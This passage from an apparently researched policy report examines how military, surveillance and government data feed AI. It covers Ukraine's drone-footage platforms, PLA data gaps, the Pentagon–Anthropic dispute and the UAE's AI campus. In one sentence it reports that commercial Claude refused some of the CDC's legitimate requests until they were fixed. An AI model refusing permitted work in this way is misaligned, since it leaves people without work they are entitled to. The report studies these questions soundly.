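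The system was still useful because it let people work much faster. The NGA's director said that a team of 20 at the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match or exceed the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Breaking Defense, 2025). Better recognition probably explains only part of this, since the software also brings many sources together on one screen.

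Pierson thinks American agencies now have the technology but are slow to use it. The relevant images are scattered across agencies and classification levels, and the rules often stop developers from seeing the data they need to retrain a model. China's civilian agencies have a similar problem with "data islands".

### Ukraine's battlefield datasets

Ukraine has gathered millions of hours of drone footage since February 2022, along with systematic combat records, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates how fast the archive grows.

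Developers can train directly on much less footage. Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's training platform, offers five million frames, which would make only 56 hours of continuous video at 25 frames per second. According to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026), the American labelling company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models for drones on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. At the same rate, that is 45 billion frames, or 9,000 times as many. Much of the work is choosing and labelling the useful frames.

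The pictures in Avengers Labs come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). These pictures are very close to the input a targeting model will receive in use.

Ukraine opened its data in stages during 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January | Ukraine launches the Brave1 Dataroom with the American software company Palantir, for Ukrainian defence companies |
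| March | The defence ministry opens a training platform to allies |
| June | More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the Dataroom |
| August | Britain becomes the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs |
| September | Ukraine opens the platform to as many as 12 British companies |
| November | Denmark's military AI centre gains access |

Gosselin-Malo (2026) describes the January step in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, and The Star describes the March one in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) gives the June figure. Mukhina (2026) covers the British companies in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, and Teige (2026) covers Denmark in *Danish Military Joins Ukraine's AI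 Lab*.

The most important condition is that the data can't leave the platform. A company brings its model to the platform, trains it there and takes away the result, so Ukraine can still offer the data to the next partner. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, and Mukhina describes the British arrangement as a trade for AI technology. According to Teige, Kyiv also decides whether foreign forces have to pay. EconoTimes found that public announcements about the Dataroom did not specify data rights or commercial terms, so outsiders can't tell who may sell a model trained there, or to whom.

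Antoniuk reported that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a full list of the targets present, and it doesn't count false alarms. The figure also comes from a ministry that is offering access to the data in return for help.

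In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that drones that can steer themselves over the last part of their flight hit their target about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for manually controlled drones. Much of this gain comes from resistance to jamming, since a drone that steers itself no longer needs a radio link. The estimate therefore shows that AI on a drone is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much better a model performs when it is trained on five million frames rather than fewer.

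Ukraine still has the clearest data advantage in this field, which it gained by fighting a war. Its allies can't film Russian armour under fire anywhere else, although Russia can collect similar footage of Ukrainian forces. But the advantage is narrow, since pictures of tanks on Ukrainian farmland would be of limited use in a naval war around Taiwan. It also fades quickly, because the innovation cycle at the front lasts months or even weeks, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*.

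### What the Chinese military lacks

Chinese defence experts complain that their military has too little useful data. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed their articles in Chinese journals, most from before October 2022. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others said that the PLA tracked its data poorly and that its branches had trouble sharing it.

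The experts' deeper worry is that China has not fought a war for more than 40 years. Its forces collect data in exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on that data might behave differently in a real battle. Simulations are slow and expensive. Some experts argued that even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the recordings correctly. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. They may have had reasons to exaggerate, since researchers who describe a gap are often asking for money to close it, but several of their complaints are specific.

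The PLA's purchasing records are consistent with these complaints. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many concern data that the PLA has yet to collect or can't yet combine. To find American submarines, for example, it first has to know what the ocean normally sounds like, so it asked for projects to record underwater noise and map salinity and temperature. It also wanted software to strengthen weak sensor signals, combine data from different sensors and recognise camouflaged people. In one request, it asked for radio signals to be analysed with "weak supervision", a method developers use when they lack accurate labels.

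Such requests show what the PLA wants, but even a military with plenty of data might want more. Most of the contracts were small and many had to be finished within three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues consider many of them experiments. They don't know which projects worked. According to The Decoder, the same three researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that the PLA was short of classified imagery and of recorded electromagnetic signatures, the emissions that identify a particular radar or radio.

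CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, which analysed 343 AI contracts from 2020, found Chinese companies that obtained foreign data and resold it to defence customers. This suggests that China's own records do not meet the PLA's needs.

### Where data about people helps

Military bases use personal data much as the police do. The PLA's requests include cameras that recognise people wearing masks and storage for at least five million faces. One request was for visitor terminals that exchange information with the Ministry of Public Security's mobile police network, according to Probasco and colleagues. Chinese companies had done very well in facial recognition tests by then, so population data benefits the PLA here. The data helps keep intruders out of Chinese bases, but it won't identify an American sailor whose face isn't in the register.

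Data on citizens also helps the PLA watch its own troops. One request was for a tool to search WeChat and Alipay records on phones for signs of gambling, and another was for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people. The researchers could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians.

Military AI used against an enemy needs data on the enemy's population. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported an extreme case, in which an Israeli army system called Lavender had used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score how likely each was to be a militant, and had marked up to 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the system had been right about 90% of the time in a sample that was checked. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. The army denied using AI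 to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

A country can collect such data without controlling the territory it comes from. In 2022 Ukraine began to identify dead Russian soldiers with software from the American company Clearview AI, which had gathered more than two billion pictures from the Russian social network VKontakte. Russians had posted the pictures themselves, so neither Ukraine nor the United States had to be a surveillance state to do this.

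China has obtained foreigners' data too. In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel agency, including background investigations for security clearances. Commercial data can serve a similar purpose. According to American Affairs, researchers have repeatedly shown that it is easy to identify American and allied service members through social media, dating and messaging apps.

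The PLA wants to use this kind of information for what it calls cognitive domain operations, which aim to change what people believe and decide. It asked for a system to analyse individuals' online footprints, a platform to map their social circles, and a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. China recently published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers it accused of spreading separatist propaganda. This confirms that China uses personal data to intimidate people, but there is much less evidence that AI has made such campaigns more persuasive.

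### General-purpose models and specialised data

Armed forces now also use frontier models that companies built for general use. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, in its January 2026 operation in Venezuela and in the Iran war, which began after Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on the model's use. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found that at least a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 mentioned DeepSeek's models. In one document, the PLA requested a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

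These models reduce the need for specialised data most in work with text. A model trained on trillions of tokens can already summarise, translate and compare reports. The NGA has started to train companies' models on its own archive of reports, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). The companies supply the general ability, which took huge amounts of compute to produce, and the agency adds knowledge the companies could not get elsewhere.

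Large models can also help with images. A vision model trained on a wide range of images may learn a new type of vehicle from far fewer labelled examples, or draft labels for people to correct. Pierson writes that such models have already reduced the need for large, purpose-built sets of labelled data. But they can't reliably recognise a camouflage pattern that nobody has photographed, and public data contains few recordings of foreign submarines. Somebody also has to test the model on real examples before a commander can trust it.

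Small drones can't carry a frontier model either. V4-Pro needs more than ten H100s, which together draw at least seven kilowatts. Developers therefore put a much smaller model on the drone and can use a large one on the ground to help train it. The small model still has to work with images from the drone's camera, so frames like Ukraine's remain valuable for training and testing.

Compute therefore replaces some military data, which favours the United States, but the effect on China is smaller than the hardware gap suggests. The PLA can download an open-weight model and run a copy on two servers, and export controls can hardly prevent that. The controls matter more if the PLA wants to run thousands of copies or train a large model on its own sensor data. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, and they warn that looser controls would make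 the PLA's work easier.

In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Emily Goldman and Robert Grossman argue that racing to deploy AI is "the wrong race", because powerful models are spreading to everyone. They want armed forces to compete instead on how well they collect data, build models from it and use those models. If they are right, open-weight models will make combat data more valuable, because two armies that start from the same model can still train it on data from different wars.

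## Government data and company models in the United States and the United Arab Emirates

The governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hold detailed records on almost everyone who lives in their countries, but neither is known to have used those records to improve a frontier model. American companies lead in AI because they have chips, researchers and money. The US government depends on these companies' models, and in 2026 it fought one of the companies in court over the terms for using its models. The UAE has data and money, but it needs American permission to import advanced chips and recruits many of its researchers from abroad.

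### What American agencies hold and buy

The US government's records on residents are spread across agencies, with no single file on each person. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives about 160 million individual tax returns a year, the Social Security Administration has the earnings history of almost every worker, and public health insurance programmes hold the medical claims of well over 100 million people. In 2019 Congress's auditors reported that the FBI could search more than 641 million face photographs, many from state driving-licence registers.

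Federal agencies also buy data from brokers, which collect it from phone apps, advertisers and public registers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a 2022 report that such data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as the results of targeted spying. The National Security Agency confirmed in 2024 that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

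Local police also use number-plate readers, many of them supplied by Flock Safety. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Flock's system with five others, including the Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang. It finds weak oversight, and police using administrative records, in both democracies and autocracies. It also argues that systems split among many organisations can escape scrutiny because each organisation holds only a small part of the responsibility. The paper studies repression, so it does not test whether any of this data improves AI.

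### Joining the databases

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. Immigration officials have since sought tax and health records to find people to deport. They asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 it supplied only about 47,000, or fewer than 4%, largely because it could not match the other names to its files. American databases are therefore hard to join, as China's are.

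US law limits how agencies share personal records, but unevenly. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing a person's records without consent, but it has a dozen exceptions, including one for any "routine use" the agency has announced. Tax law is stricter and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. Courts have blocked some of the recent transfers and allowed others. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump's cost-cutting team see Social Security records, and in November a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law by sharing addresses.

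The United States collects data on most of its population. Whether it is a surveillance state depends on the limits on that data, which are weak for data that agencies buy and stronger for data that people must give them.

### Whether citizens' records reach AI developers

American rules generally keep non-public government records out of commercial models. Since 2025 the White House budget office has told agencies that their AI contracts must bar companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. An agency could consent without outsiders finding out, but no frontier developer is known to have trained on tax, benefit or police records.

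Government records would probably add little to a model's training data. If each of 160 million tax returns were 2,000 tokens long, a year of returns would total 320 billion tokens, or 1.6% of a 20-trillion-token training run. Almost all of that text would be the same form with different numbers. A model can also memorise parts of its training text, so a company that trained on tax returns would risk revealing people's incomes to its customers.

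Published government documents are far more useful. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection used to train many early language models, drew about a fifth of its raw text from court opinions, patents and medical research, much of it from free public archives. American copyright law helps because it does not protect works by federal employees. But Chinese developers can download the same documents, so American companies gain no lasting advantage from them.

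### The Genesis Mission

The government also owns scientific data that no company could easily reproduce. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to link the data, supercomputers and experimental equipment of its 17 national laboratories into one platform for AI. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

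Much of the laboratories' data comes from simulations, which produce labelled examples automatically. A physicist enters the shape of a fusion reactor's magnets, for instance, and the computer calculates how the hot gas inside will behave. A model trained on thousands of these shapes and results can estimate the result for a new shape without repeating the calculation. If the simulation takes an hour and the model takes a second, researchers can screen 3,600 designs in the time they once needed for one, then run the full simulation on the best few.

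In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It announced more than $320 million for the platform that month and another $293 million for research projects in March 2026. The two sums total less than 2% of the capital cost of Colossus 2, though they exclude the laboratories' ordinary budgets and existing machines. The largest planned addition, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the B200's rated speed, that is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of Colossus 2.

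The mission's early results were mostly organisational. In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 scientific problems, and the order gave it until 21 August to demonstrate the platform on at least one. A successful demonstration would show that the platform's parts work together, but it would take longer to find out whether the mission produces discoveries that researchers would otherwise have missed.

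Companies can take part without receiving copies of the most sensitive data. In 2025, for example, OpenAI brought one of its reasoning models to the data by installing it on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that nuclear-weapons scientists use. If Genesis data does improve commercial models, the United States will have a data advantage in some sciences. That advantage would come from decades of spending on experiments and simulations, not surveillance.

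### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

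In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, if an agency can legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers, a contract for all lawful uses lets it have a model analyse them.

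Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat it as essential to national security.

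Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The ban soon affected the Department of Energy, whose Genesis Mission included Anthropic as a partner. The department's nuclear security agency told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

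### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon had reasonable grounds to see a risk |
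| Effect | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its technical case. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see the questions, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself, so the Pentagon can test a version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

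The appeals court majority in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon's judgment. It took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might stop working and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the judges had signalled this view at the May hearing, when they called the model unpredictable and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a real concern, but it applies to every company's models.

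A better argument for the Pentagon concerns contracts. The America First Policy Institute supports the administration's position, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't rely on a tool when planning if its terms might rule it out during a crisis. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

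On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

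### Who controls a military model

The government controls a model once it has a working copy. Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them and no way to check whether they were kept. The company has power earlier, during training, when it decides what the model can do and which requests it will refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped the agency fix the problem.

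The company also decides whether to supply its next model. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, it was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. Lin cited the talks as evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage. The talks also show how hard it is for a government that can't build an equivalent model to do without a leading developer.

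The Pentagon depends more on a small group of companies than on Anthropic alone. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One company's refusal therefore can't prevent a lawful use that a competitor will support.

Open-weight models make such a refusal even less effective. Suppose an agency wanted a model to read 1,000 tokens of bought data on each of 340 million people every day. With 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek's V3, and two operations per parameter for each token, this would take 2.5 × 10^22 operations a day. About 730 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do it, for roughly $44,000 a day at the rental price assumed earlier. Collecting the data and checking the results would cost much more. This estimate leaves out long written answers, but compute probably would not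 stop a rich country from doing this, and legal limits and the quality of the data matter more.

### Residents' and patients' data in the UAE

The UAE has far fewer people than the United States but puts fewer limits on its government. About 11 million people live there, nearly 90% of them foreigners, and every resident must have an identity card backed by fingerprints and a photograph. In 2023 The New York Times reported that Dubai's facial-recognition programme could identify anyone who passed one of at least 10,000 cameras, using a database linked to identity cards and airport pictures. The country's 2021 data protection law exempts government data and the security services, and people have little chance of challenging surveillance in court. The UAE therefore fits the definition of a surveillance state more clearly than the United States.

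The UAE's health data is unusually complete. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, connects the records of its hospitals and clinics through one exchange, called Malaffi. A national programme aims to sequence the genomes of a million Emirati citizens, which would be nearly all of them. Researchers with both genomes and medical histories can look for genes that raise the risk of a disease. They could build useful medical models this way, particularly for Arab patients, who are rare in most genetic databases. But the country's population of 11 million is small for studying rare diseases.

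The company G42 connects much of this data to the AI industry. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, and oversees some of Abu Dhabi's largest investment funds. In 2023, G42's health business combined with a state investor's hospitals to form M42, which runs the genome programme and Malaffi. In 2020, the Associated Press linked G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that American officials had reportedly identified as a spying tool. ToTok's founders denied this.

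### Emirati models

The UAE's best-known models show no visible benefit from government data. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which led a popular ranking of open-weight models. It has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages from Common Crawl. By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3, released 15 months later. V3 was much more capable, partly because of better published methods and partly because of DeepSeek's engineers.

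Good Arabic text was scarce when a G42 company and its partners trained Jais, a model released in 2023. They translated English text by machine and used the Arabic data more than once to reach 116 billion Arabic tokens. Surveillance could not easily have supplied more text, because camera footage and identity records contain hardly any prose.

In September 2025 G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it on an open-weight model from Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some test questions had appeared in the training data and that the comparison with rival models was unfair. The university has since trained a larger model from scratch. These are respectable efforts for a small country, but none has been a frontier model.

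### The Abu Dhabi campus and its licences

The UAE's larger ambition is to host AI for others. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

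Contractors have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and G42's data-centre company has begun testing the site's systems, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reported the news in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026. The buildings are not yet in operation. If the operators fill them as densely as Colossus 2, they will hold about 230,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times as many as Huawei's site at Horinger had in August. The first 200 megawatts are only 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

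The UAE can build quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put data centres first. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that large projects take about 22 months there from approval to running chips and 24 months in the United States, excluding any delays from the war. By its calculation, a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would, so speed attracts developers more than cheap energy does.

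Electricity may still limit the full campus, which would use 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at five gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand.

The United States decides how many chips the site gets. American rules have required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE since 2023, partly because officials feared that China would gain access to them through G42. G42 sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment to win Washington's trust, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

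Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting rules. At the B200's rated speed, those chips would match about 80,000 H100s, or 7% of what a full one-gigawatt data centre would hold. American operators such as Microsoft obtain their own licences, so they can fill a data centre in Abu Dhabi that G42 could not have filled itself.

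### The war in Iran

The war showed that licences can't protect data centres from military attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. In April, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed the site on a map beside an air base that American aircraft use. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

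The government has been revising its plans as a result, according to six sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), published in The Straits Times. It may build smaller sites around the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus, add air defences and put some facilities underground. Reuters could not find out whether officials had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. The first phase is going ahead with extra protection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026).

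Dispersal would do little harm to a service such as ChatGPT, because each site can run its own copies of a model. It would make very large training runs harder, because the chips would have to exchange updates over long distances. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE and the United States top among ten countries by the value of a new data centre, but a delay of a year and a half would drop the UAE to fourth.

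Investors remain interested. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, the DigiTimes reporter Jim Lee (2026) writes that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, and that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. The UAE may therefore gain a stake in frontier models that it can't yet build.

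### Surveillance demand, chips and people

| Input | United States | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | Covers about 340 million people; spread across agencies, with some enforceable limits | Covers about 11 million people; closely linked, with few limits |
| Chips | About three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 | The first 200 megawatts of the campus in testing; imports need US licences |
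| People | Employs 32% of NeurIPS authors, many of them from China | Small local supply; recruits heavily abroad |
| Money | Mainly large companies and private investors | Mainly state funds, with more than $1.5 trillion in Abu Dhabi |

Government demand for surveillance could help Emirati AI companies, as police contracts helped Chinese facial-recognition firms. G42's listed subsidiary Presight fits this pattern. It sells data analysis to public bodies, earned about $600 million in 2024, and has won government customers abroad.

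Presight's success is evidence that a data company can become profitable through government demand. It is little evidence about frontier models, which also need chips and engineers. More camera footage would not have replaced the chips used to train Falcon 180B or kept its developers from leaving. The Technology Innovation Institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so even the UAE's most prominent model depended on an American company's machines. Several of Falcon's developers worked for a French company and soon left to found a start-up in Paris.

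Hosting a data centre doesn't give a government control of the models inside it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can tax and regulate the operators and demand local partners, but still relies on foreign suppliers for hardware and new models. The risks they list of relying on the Gulf include its governments' desire to use AI for surveillance and social control, their close ties to China, and the danger of military attack. American chips and models could therefore strengthen Emirati surveillance, which reverses the usual claim that surveillance strengthens AI.

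The campus may soon give G42 enough chips that a shortage could no longer explain the absence of an Emirati frontier model. If the first gigawatt opens and G42 receives a fifth of it, the company will have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. The country's ability to attract and keep researchers would then matter most.
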